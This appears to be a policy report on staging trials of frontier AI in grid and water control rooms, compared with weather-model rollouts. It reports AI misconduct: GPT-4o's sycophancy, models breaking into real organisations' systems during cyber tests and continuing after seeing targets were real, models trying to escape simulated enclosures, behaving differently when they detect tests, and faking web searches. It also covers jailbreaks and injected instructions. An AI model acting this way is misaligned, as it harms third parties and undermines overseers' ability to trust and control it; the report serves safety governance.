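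A staged trial begins when someone proposes to deploy a system, but in these organisations AI was often introduced without a proposal. Interviewees said that suppliers switched on AI features in software the operator had already approved, sometimes mentioning AI only in small print. One complained that suppliers "change the model whenever they want". An operator could therefore complete a parallel run and be using a different model a week later. NCEP gives every model a version number and announces changes to its output so that users know when to test again. An operator would need version numbers and notices of changes from its suppliers too, probably as a term of the contract.

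Unapproved use also makes trials harder to interpret. If a utility compares engineers with an AI assistant to engineers without one, some of the second group may be using ChatGPT on their phones. The trial would then underestimate both the benefits and the risks of the assistant.

A slow trial could make the problem worse. Some of these companies plan their spending in four- or five-year cycles, and interviewees said that delays in providing approved tools kept the unapproved use going. If a utility took a year to test a document assistant, its staff would probably spend that year using an untested one. It makes more sense to approve office tools quickly and save the long trials for AI used in advice and control. Some of the organisations already restrict public chatbots only after providing an alternative.

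### How developers release a model

A frontier model goes through the developer's own stages of testing before it reaches an operator. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these stages for updates to ChatGPT. Staff run automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced designers also talk to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests mainly cover what a malicious user could do with the model. For the most capable models, people inside and outside the company also try to make the model misbehave.

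If the results are good, the company gives a small number of users the new version in an A/B test and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of people using the old version. It then releases the update to everyone, watches what happens, and can go back to the old version.

OpenAI says outside testers have also examined early versions of major models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 they tested, among other things, whether it could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers or help with cyberattacks.

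These stages are much like those weather centres use. The automated tests are like a retrospective run, the vibe checks are like a test bed, and the A/B test is like limited use. But no stage is really equivalent to the parallel run, in which forecasters still have the old model's forecast to rely on. People in an A/B test act on the new model's answers from the first day.

The first stage, in which the developer trains the model and uses it internally, also carries more risk than it does in forecasting. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the final version start too late. It gives the example of a 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research traces the attack to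 a much earlier point in development than the final version.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o passed OpenAI's release procedure, but the company withdrew it within days. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024.

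In the later stages of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal can reward flattery, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

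The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who had mental health problems or had come to depend on the chatbot.

Before OpenAI released the update, the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had not asked them to look specifically for flattery and had no launch test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company chose to release the update rather than hold back a model with good scores because of a few people's impressions.

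The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal data showed that something was wrong. Late that night staff reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

#### Which gate failed?

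Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated and A/B tests overrule testers' informal "vibe checks". OpenAI largely agreed. The US National Weather Service sided with critics of its new global model when it paused the model in 2019, but those critics could point to specific forecast snowstorms that never came. OpenAI's testers had only a vague unease, and a company would release very little if it stopped every time testers felt that way.

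The A/B test was probably the weaker check. OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on users' approval, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. NCEP avoids this problem by scoring its AI models against observations as well as analyses. For an independent check, OpenAI could have tested the model on conversations in which the user is plainly wrong and scored whether it said so.

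Under the go/no-go criteria, only the safety tests could block a launch. These tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and none covered flattery. Nobody had decided in advance what to do if the scores and the experts disagreed.

The fallback worked well. OpenAI still had the old model and restored it in about the time ECMWF needed to withdraw AIFS version 1.1. The company did much worse at notifying users. It expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it properly, so someone who used ChatGPT at work that weekend got advice from a different model than on Wednesday, without knowing it.

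OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as flattery, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was people's judgement. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an "alpha" stage for users who want to try some updates early. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI gave no threshold for how much flattery is too much and did not say who makes the final decision.

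### Outside evaluators

Until late 2026, outside testers mostly saw what the developer chose to show them, shortly before release. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared this to the way regulators place supervisors inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

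Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from their reports but cannot veto publication, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

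The lack of a veto is an improvement. METR staff had reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report under older terms that let Anthropic stop them from publishing anything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed nothing.

Redactions can still remove much of the evidence behind a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, so readers at least know how much is missing.

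A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December because the material could help competitors speed up, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The request seems reasonable, because the risk of helping competitors is a much weaker reason to withhold the material from a committee that can read it in private than to withhold it from the public.

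Even with these limits, METR has published a disagreement with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A threshold is of limited use if careful readers of the same evidence can't agree whether a model has crossed it.

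#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements differ quite a bit:

| Assessor | What it studies | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
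| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind; a second study of monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

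Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), stresses its right to explain publicly what it could not examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the other terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, they may say that it declined.

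Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit. Transluce staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a more critical view from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

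The more basic objection is that evaluators can inform a decision but cannot stop it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff are socially too close to the company. Gyges wrote a month before the announcement, but the point about authority still stands. A bank supervisor has legal authority, and NCEP's operations staff can send a faulty model back to its developers. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's board committee, but its published terms do not let it delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

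For a power company, these reports are useful background at best. The OpenAI assessors mostly study whether a model works against its developer during training and internal use. They do not test whether it gives sound advice about a transformer fault, so the company still has to run its own trial.

### What the rules ask of operators

None of the main rules for infrastructure operators requires a parallel run of a frontier model.

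The EU's AI Act comes closest. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a safety component in running road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Systems that sort emergency calls or dispatch ambulances are also high-risk. The system's provider must test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and keep collecting data on its performance after the sale. The operator must assign competent people to oversee the system, and must monitor how it works and suspend it if it becomes dangerous.

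The Act also allows trials in real conditions before a high-risk system goes on the market. The provider needs the authorities' approval for its test plan, and it must be possible to reverse or ignore the AI's output. The trial can normally last up to six months and can be extended once. A parallel run would fit these conditions, but the Act does not require one.

Office chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk category, so the Act's strictest duties would not cover most of the use that the Australian interviews found. Those duties probably do not apply to operators yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

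In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia and several allied countries issued joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and breakers. The agencies advise operators to test AI before it reaches live systems, keep people responsible for decisions, and make sure the plant can continue safely if the AI fails. They also warn against leaving safety decisions to large language models. The guidance is voluntary, and it leaves each operator to decide how long to test and what counts as a pass.

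North American grid operators must follow binding standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). These predate frontier AI but still apply to the systems it might run on. For the most important control systems, operators must test a change before making it and record the results. The test checks cybersecurity, so a model could pass it and still give bad advice about switching. NERC also requires control centres to have backup arrangements and each company to name a senior manager responsible for its cybersecurity programme.

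| | Parallel run | Written criteria | Named decision-maker | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Allowed, not required | Yes, from the provider | Overseers, but nobody to approve the switch | A way to stop the system; backup plans optional |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | No, but testing before live use | Left to the operator | People stay responsible | Yes, but voluntary |
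| NERC standards | No, but a test before a change | For cybersecurity only | A senior manager for cybersecurity | Yes, for control centres |

Other infrastructure laws are more general. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers 11 sectors and does not single out any technology. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues explain that it requires operators to register assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a programme for managing risks, including those from suppliers. These requirements rely on operators knowing which systems they have. An operator with widespread unapproved AI use does not know this, so it can appear to comply while having no record of where AI influenced a document or a decision.

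The US federal bills pending in December 2026 mainly target the companies that build frontier models. White notes that Amodei has also proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors. These measures might make the models safer, but they would not require a water company to keep its old procedure ready or record who may approve the switch.

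### Testing on the public

Developers argue that they must release models in stages because laboratory tests can't anticipate everything people will do with them. The GPT-4o case supports this, because two days of general use revealed a fault that every earlier stage had missed. By 2025 many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it had seen less of a year earlier, and the tests had not kept up with this change.

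The objection is that these users had not agreed to be tested on, and some were probably in a bad state when the chatbot encouraged their anger or impulses. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a list of changes before each update and the option to defer or decline it. The request is modest, and weather centres already give their users such a list.

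The size of each stage matters for both arguments. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A test with 10,000 users would most likely not reveal it. With a million users, about ten people would be harmed in a week, which might be enough for an attentive company to notice. A release to 500 million would quickly reveal the fault, but about 5,000 people would be harmed in a week. OpenAI went from a small test to all its users in two days. An intermediate stage would have exposed far fewer people, though it would not have removed the problem of consent.

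Consent is harder to get in critical infrastructure. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can stop using it, but a household cannot easily choose another water supply. The EU's rules require informed consent from people who take part in a real-world trial. A grid operator could get that consent from its control-room staff, but could hardly get it from everyone who uses its electricity.

Operators can avoid part of the conflict by learning from real data before the AI affects anyone. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes this for teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. The AI suggests searches of the security logs, other software checks each search against fixed rules, and a person approves the sensitive ones. The system would work first on past incidents, then on staged attacks, then in shadow mode, and finally in limited live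 use. The AI can read data but not change anything, though a careless search could still expose private information or run up a large bill. The design has not yet shown results in live use.

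## Where does the comparison with weather forecasting break down?

Weather centres trial AI models successfully even though nobody can fully explain why a model produces a particular forecast. ECMWF could see that its network was predicting rain under clear skies in the Fens without understanding the network. A frontier model's answers can't be fully explained either, which makes faults harder to repair, but a trial can still find them. However, weather trials work for reasons that have more to do with the task than with the model, and many of those reasons no longer apply when a frontier model works as an agent in a control room.

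### An agent changes what happens next

Suppose a grid operator restores power to a district in 50 switching steps, while an agent in shadow mode proposes each step. The agent agrees with the operator 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it agrees on all 50 is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

The agent would therefore have departed from the operator's sequence at least once in about 40% of procedures. As in air traffic control, shadow mode cannot show what would have happened next. On average, about 10 of the 50 scored steps come after a first disagreement, in situations the agent might never have reached by itself. The agent would have to agree with the operator on 99.9% of steps to match 95% of whole procedures.

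The 60% refers to full agreement with the operator rather than success, since some departures may be as good as the operator's choice. If the disagreements cluster in a few difficult procedures, more than 60% will match from start to finish. But one real mistake can lead to others. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models a robot whose error rate rises by a fixed amount after each error, because the error takes it into situations that its training did not cover. If the rate starts at 1% and rises by five percentage points each time, the chance of a flawless run is still 60%, but the expected number of errors in 50 steps rises from 0.5 to about 2.1. A test that replays recorded steps would still give 0.5.

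Researchers have met this problem in cars trained to drive by imitating people. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a car that drifts from the human driver's path enters situations that are rare in its training data, where its errors can build up until it leaves the route or crashes. Scores based on distance from the recorded path often don't measure whether the car avoids collisions or recovers from its own mistakes, so researchers have added simulations in which the car's actions determine what it sees next.

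An AI weather model also builds each step of a forecast on its own previous step, so its errors grow. But its forecasts do not change the weather, so forecasters can compare the forecast for day ten with the actual weather that day.

The best evidence that replay can still be useful comes from an OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations that an earlier model had handled, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers and compared the rates with those they measured after release. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

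The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2. They blamed most of their largest errors on differences between the test environment and the real ChatGPT. Even with a perfect test environment, using the old model's conversations would have caused errors of up to a factor of about 2.5.

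For chat, it matters surprisingly little that the old model shaped the situations. Control rooms are harder because the method replaces only one answer at a time, and an agent that operates breakers changes the grid directly. In a conversation, the user also decides what happens next.

### How far simulators help

A simulator can let the agent follow its own plan to the end. Williams and colleagues tried this with roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another language model to simulate the software tools' responses. A third model was shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the third model chose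 the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulation can look realistic and still be wrong about the consequences of an action. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) warns that many learned simulators do well on recorded data but much worse once a system acts inside them. Records show what followed from the actions people took, but may not show what other actions would have caused. For example, if operators open a certain line only when demand is low, a simulator trained on their logs may treat opening it as safe at any time. The problem goes away if the log contains everything the operators knew when they decided, but control-room logs probably leave out many phone calls and much of what operators know from experience.

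Power grids have an advantage here because engineers can calculate power flows from equations, much as a physics-based model calculates the weather. They can test an unusual switching order in simulation even if they have never seen it tried. But they have no such equations for a field crew that misunderstands an instruction, or for a colleague who checks less carefully because the agent is usually right. Simulators can therefore supply much of the missing feedback about equipment, but far less about people.

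### Decisions with no right answer

A weather centre knows within days whether a forecast was right, but a control room often never learns whether an agent's recommendation was right. Suppose a transformer is running hot. The agent recommends waiting, but the operator moves load away from the transformer, and it survives. Nobody can tell whether it would also have survived the wait, so the trial cannot establish whether the operator or the agent was right.

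As in air traffic control, agreement with the operator is a poor substitute because a good alternative to the operator's choice counts as an error. Guan and colleagues note that some newer driving tests include human preferences in the scoring. An operator could similarly ask experienced staff to rate the agent's proposals, but this is slow, whereas a weather centre scores millions of values automatically. If an agent makes 200 proposals a day and each takes 15 minutes to judge, the reviewers need 50 working hours for every day of the trial, so in practice they would judge a sample.

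AI can judge faster, but its mistakes then become part of the result. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5 to label misbehaviour both before and after release. That makes the two rates comparable, but if GPT-5 consistently overlooked some kind of deception, the predicted and measured rates would both be too low and still agree.

The contrast with weather is easy to exaggerate. Meteorologists also disagree about what happened, for example about which heat records were really broken. And engineers can check much of a control room's work, such as whether a summary left out an alarm, whether a cited procedure exists, or whether a switching order would break a safety rule. Judgements made under pressure are the hardest to check, and they are also where an AI's advice would matter most.

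### Models that recognise a test

An AI weather model receives the same kind of numbers in a parallel run as in service, and nothing in them marks the run as a trial. Frontier models work with text and tools, and their tests often have an obvious format, such as an exam question.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The judgments depend partly on style, since every model found sessions written by Claude models more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The benchmark measures only how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, not how often they think about the question unprompted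 or whether it affects what they do.

Other work suggests that models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests of whether models behave as intended. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, found that a model that detects a test may try harder to pass, or may agree more readily to a harmful request because the consequences don't appear to be real. A trial could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested.

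Operators cannot rely only on watching the model more closely. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The strongest reply is that a parallel run is a good remedy for this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify sessions, it labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions from each group of ordinary tests as tests. It labelled only 5.1% of replayed ChatGPT conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for live ones, so real inputs made the trial look almost the same as service to the model.

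This works less well for an agent that uses tools, because in shadow mode the surrounding software blocks the agent's commands. An agent that orders a valve to close and then sees the flow unchanged has good evidence that something is odd. Hiding the block would take a simulator that returns the readings the valve would have produced, and these would have to be consistent with the live readings from the rest of the plant.

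### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Unlike a weather model, an AI system may face attackers who search for its weak points, which undermines the statistics of a trial. The zero-failure bound holds only if the trial's inputs resemble those the system will meet later. Suppose a harmful instruction works only when it contains a rare phrase that turns up once in 10 million ordinary requests. At 1,000 requests a day, the first failure by chance would take about 27 years on average, but an attacker who found the phrase could use it immediately and repeatedly.

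Shadow mode is particularly poor at testing how well an agent resists attacks. Nobody acts on the agent's output, so an attacker has little to gain by interfering with it. A six-month trial without a security incident may only mean that nobody tried, and the first serious attempt could come after the agent goes live.

Frontier models do have such weak points. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed. But the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, had grown about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Several hours is still short compared with the years a control system stays in service.

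In the grid example by Thapa and colleagues, an attacker can also get in through a model update, without interacting with the model directly. The model's unsafe advice may then change protection settings or assumptions about which power stations will run, and other software can reuse the wrong information before anyone notices its source.

Control rooms already face attackers, and a trial cannot prove that ordinary software is secure. Engineers still install it, but they test security separately and limit what each system can reach. The same approach helps with language models but is harder to apply. Ordinary software usually keeps commands apart from data, while a language model takes in both as text, so it can treat a sentence in a maintenance report as an instruction.

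### Dependence on the supplier

A weather centre owns its model or has a copy of it. ECMWF could return to its previous AI model in August 2025 only because it still had that model. Many frontier models, however, run on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can alter or withdraw them. An operator could test an assistant for a year and then lose it at a few weeks' notice, along with most of the value of the test.

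Small changes may be more common than withdrawals. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT week by week and found that it typically varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of the variation probably came from changes in what people asked. But OpenAI had also updated the standing instructions and made other adjustments during those periods, and an operator that checked only the model's name would have missed them.

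Operators that depend on one supplier can also fail together. Suppose ten grid companies each use a separately built assistant, and each assistant has a 1% chance of giving dangerous advice on a given day. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least five fail on the same day is about one in 40 million. If all ten use the same model and the fault lies in the model, that chance could be as high as 1%. Neighbouring companies often help each other in an emergency, which is much harder if they are all getting the same bad advice. Thapa and colleagues point out that these shared dependencies don't appear on a map of physical connections. For example, two water companies on opposite sides of a country may share no pipes but depend on the same model.

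Weather forecasting shares this weakness, because many regional and AI models depend on a few global systems. The difference is in how the suppliers behave. ECMWF, which its member states own, gives users months of notice before a change and lets them test the new data first. A commercial supplier could do the same, and a large customer could require it by contract. This difference is therefore the easiest to reduce, although notice doesn't protect users from a fault that nobody has found yet.

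### New models before the trial ends

NCEP's developers write a project charter 6 to 18 months before a switch. OpenAI deployed four successive GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. If a grid company had begun a six-month process with the first of these models, it would have finished in February 2026, when the model already had successors, and an 18-month process would still be running.

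Results for one version of a model may be a poor guide to the next. In 2026, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. The rate was 22% for Claude Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 31% for Opus 5. It fell from 82% for Claude Mythos 5 to 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model had concluded that something about the setting was fake. Still, the rates vary enough between versions that an operator should not assume a new version is at least as safe as the last.

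OpenAI's results are more encouraging. For GPT-5.4, predicting that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before did about as well overall as the replay method, so many kinds of misbehaviour carry over from one version to the next. Replay did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and nobody could have predicted it from records of the previous model.

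An operator can also keep using the old version. Infrastructure companies run plenty of old software, and a document assistant does not have to be the latest model, but the company then keeps the old version's faults too. An operator that spent 18 months approving Mythos 5 would have ended up with the worst model in Anthropic's exercise when a much better one was available. Weather centres face the same choice, but they decide how quickly to replace their models.

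### Trials that harm outsiders

An AI agent can break into someone else's systems during a test, whereas a badly run parallel test of a weather model might slow down a shared computer or mix test data with live data.

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets and were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software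 package that 15 real systems installed.

The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, the day it began the review. The two victims it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed the intrusions. The company later found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

At first, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. In September it judged the models more harshly, saying they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

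The first review found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. If the risk were the same in every run, a trial of 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of finding no harmful ones. But four of the six came from the same exercise, so the design of a test matters more than the number of runs.

A correct configuration would probably have prevented these incidents, but some tests need outside access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test where the model took unauthorised actions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of its work by 1 October. Williams and colleagues describe the same dilemma. A simulated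 environment may be unrealistic, but letting an untested model act on live systems may cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

The models in these hacking exercises had orders to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards, and nobody would set up a control-room trial that way. Anthropic reasonably thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. However, the company also tested models on ordinary software and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated enclosure. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

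The last figure is reassuring, but the set-up resembles shadow mode, where an agent that has to close a valve and finds its command blocked also has a task it cannot complete. The block therefore has to hold even if the agent looks for a way around it, and telling the agent that it has no access to the plant is not enough.

### What a narrow task restores

Most of these problems shrink if the AI has less to do. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for a system with deliberately limited powers and connections, so that its mistakes can't spread far. For example, a model that only sorts alarms into five levels of urgency changes nothing in the plant, so shadow mode tests nearly everything it will do. Engineers usually know within days which alarms mattered, and they can score hits, misses and false alarms as forecasters do for heavy rain.

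This is probably the best overall answer to the differences, but it has weaknesses. The supplier can still change the model, and an attacker may still be able to plant text in an alarm message. The task is also likely to grow. Operators who trust the rankings will want the model to explain them and then to recommend what to do, which is advice the trial did not cover.

A narrow task also weakens the case for using a frontier model. A small model trained only on alarms might work just as well. The company could own it, freeze it and test it for as long as it liked, much as a weather centre does with its forecasting model. Frontier models are attractive because they can handle requests that nobody planned for, and no trial can collect those requests in advance.

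## What would a staged trial of a frontier model in a control room look like?

Before a crew can work on a power line, somebody has to write a switching plan, which lists the breakers and switches to open, their order, where to earth the line, and how to put everything back afterwards. A wrong step can black out a town or leave a line live while people are working on it. In this hypothetical trial, a company that runs a regional grid wants a frontier model to draft these plans for its control-room operators, who need about 20 a day.

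*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model trained for a similar task, recommending which lines to open when a utility shuts off power to reduce wildfire risk.

The company first has to define a dangerous plan, which here means one that could injure someone, damage equipment or cut off the wrong customers if the crew followed it as written. A slow or clumsy plan is poor but not dangerous. The company should also count the dangerous plans its own operators draft, so it can tell whether the model is an improvement.

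### Six stages

The team that adapts the model proposes each move to the next stage. A separate test group collects the evidence.

| Stage | What the model may touch | Criterion for moving on | What stops the trial | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Copies of old records | No dangerous plan in 3,000 past jobs | Signs that the model had seen the answers | Head of the test group |
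| Simulator | A simulated grid | The model hands over to a person in all 200 scenarios that call for it | An attempt to get round its limits | Head of the test group |
| Shadow mode | Live data, read-only | No dangerous plan in 30 days (600 plans) | A dangerous plan | Director of operations |
| Test bed | Live data, in a training room | Operators catch at least 59 of 61 planted dangerous errors | A third missed error | Director of operations |
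| Advice | The operators' screens | No dangerous plan approved in 180 days (3,600 plans) | An approved dangerous plan | Director to start, shift supervisor to stop |
| Limited authority | A short list of reversible actions | Renewal every year | An action outside the list, or one that an operator cannot cancel | Director to start, any operator to stop |

In the replay, the model gets the records of each job as they stood before the operator wrote the plan. Software checks all 3,000 drafts against the switching rules and calculates the power flows after each step. Engineers read the drafts that the software rejects and a random 300 of the rest. If nobody finds a dangerous plan, the rate is probably below 0.1% for dangers that the software can recognise. For other dangers, such as a misread note about where a crew is working, the rate is probably below 1%, because the evidence comes only from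 the 300 drafts that people read. Reading all 3,000 would take one engineer about 19 weeks at 15 minutes each.

In the simulator, engineers make things go wrong: a breaker sticks closed but shows as open, or a maintenance note contains a hidden instruction. In the 200 scenarios that count for the criterion, the right response is to stop and call an operator. *Grid-Mind* (2026) proposes a similar rule for its agent, which studies new grid connections. The agent should pass the case to a person when a calculation fails, an input is missing or it cannot trace a number to its source. Even if the model in the trial responded correctly in all 200 scenarios, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

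The closest published test is by Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*. They connected language models to a simulation of the Greek transmission network through a software layer that runs only approved tools, limits the number of steps, takes every number from the grid calculations, and blocks any action with side effects until an operator approves it. These rules held in all 1,416 runs. When the researchers removed the layer, the same model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it.

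That is good evidence for putting the limits outside the model. But the 1,416 runs were 118 tasks repeated three times with four models, so they are weaker evidence about new tasks than runs on 1,416 different tasks would be. The main model also completed only 93.7% of tasks. At 20 tasks a day, it would fail more than once a day, though most of those failures might not be dangerous.

In shadow mode, the model drafts plans that the operators don't see. Before the work begins, an engineer in the test group compares these drafts with the operators' plans and warns the control room if the model has exposed an error in an operator's plan. The comparison takes about five hours a day. If none of 600 drafts is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous plans could still be as high as 0.5% by the zero-failure formula, or one every ten days. A good model can also fail this gate. If it writes one dangerous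 plan in 2,000 on average, it has a 26% chance of writing at least one among the 600.

For the test bed, 12 operators leave their normal shifts for three weeks. The testers randomly assign half of them to work with the model and half without, and measure how long they take. They also plant dangerous errors in some drafts. If operators caught 59 of 61, that would show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of such errors.

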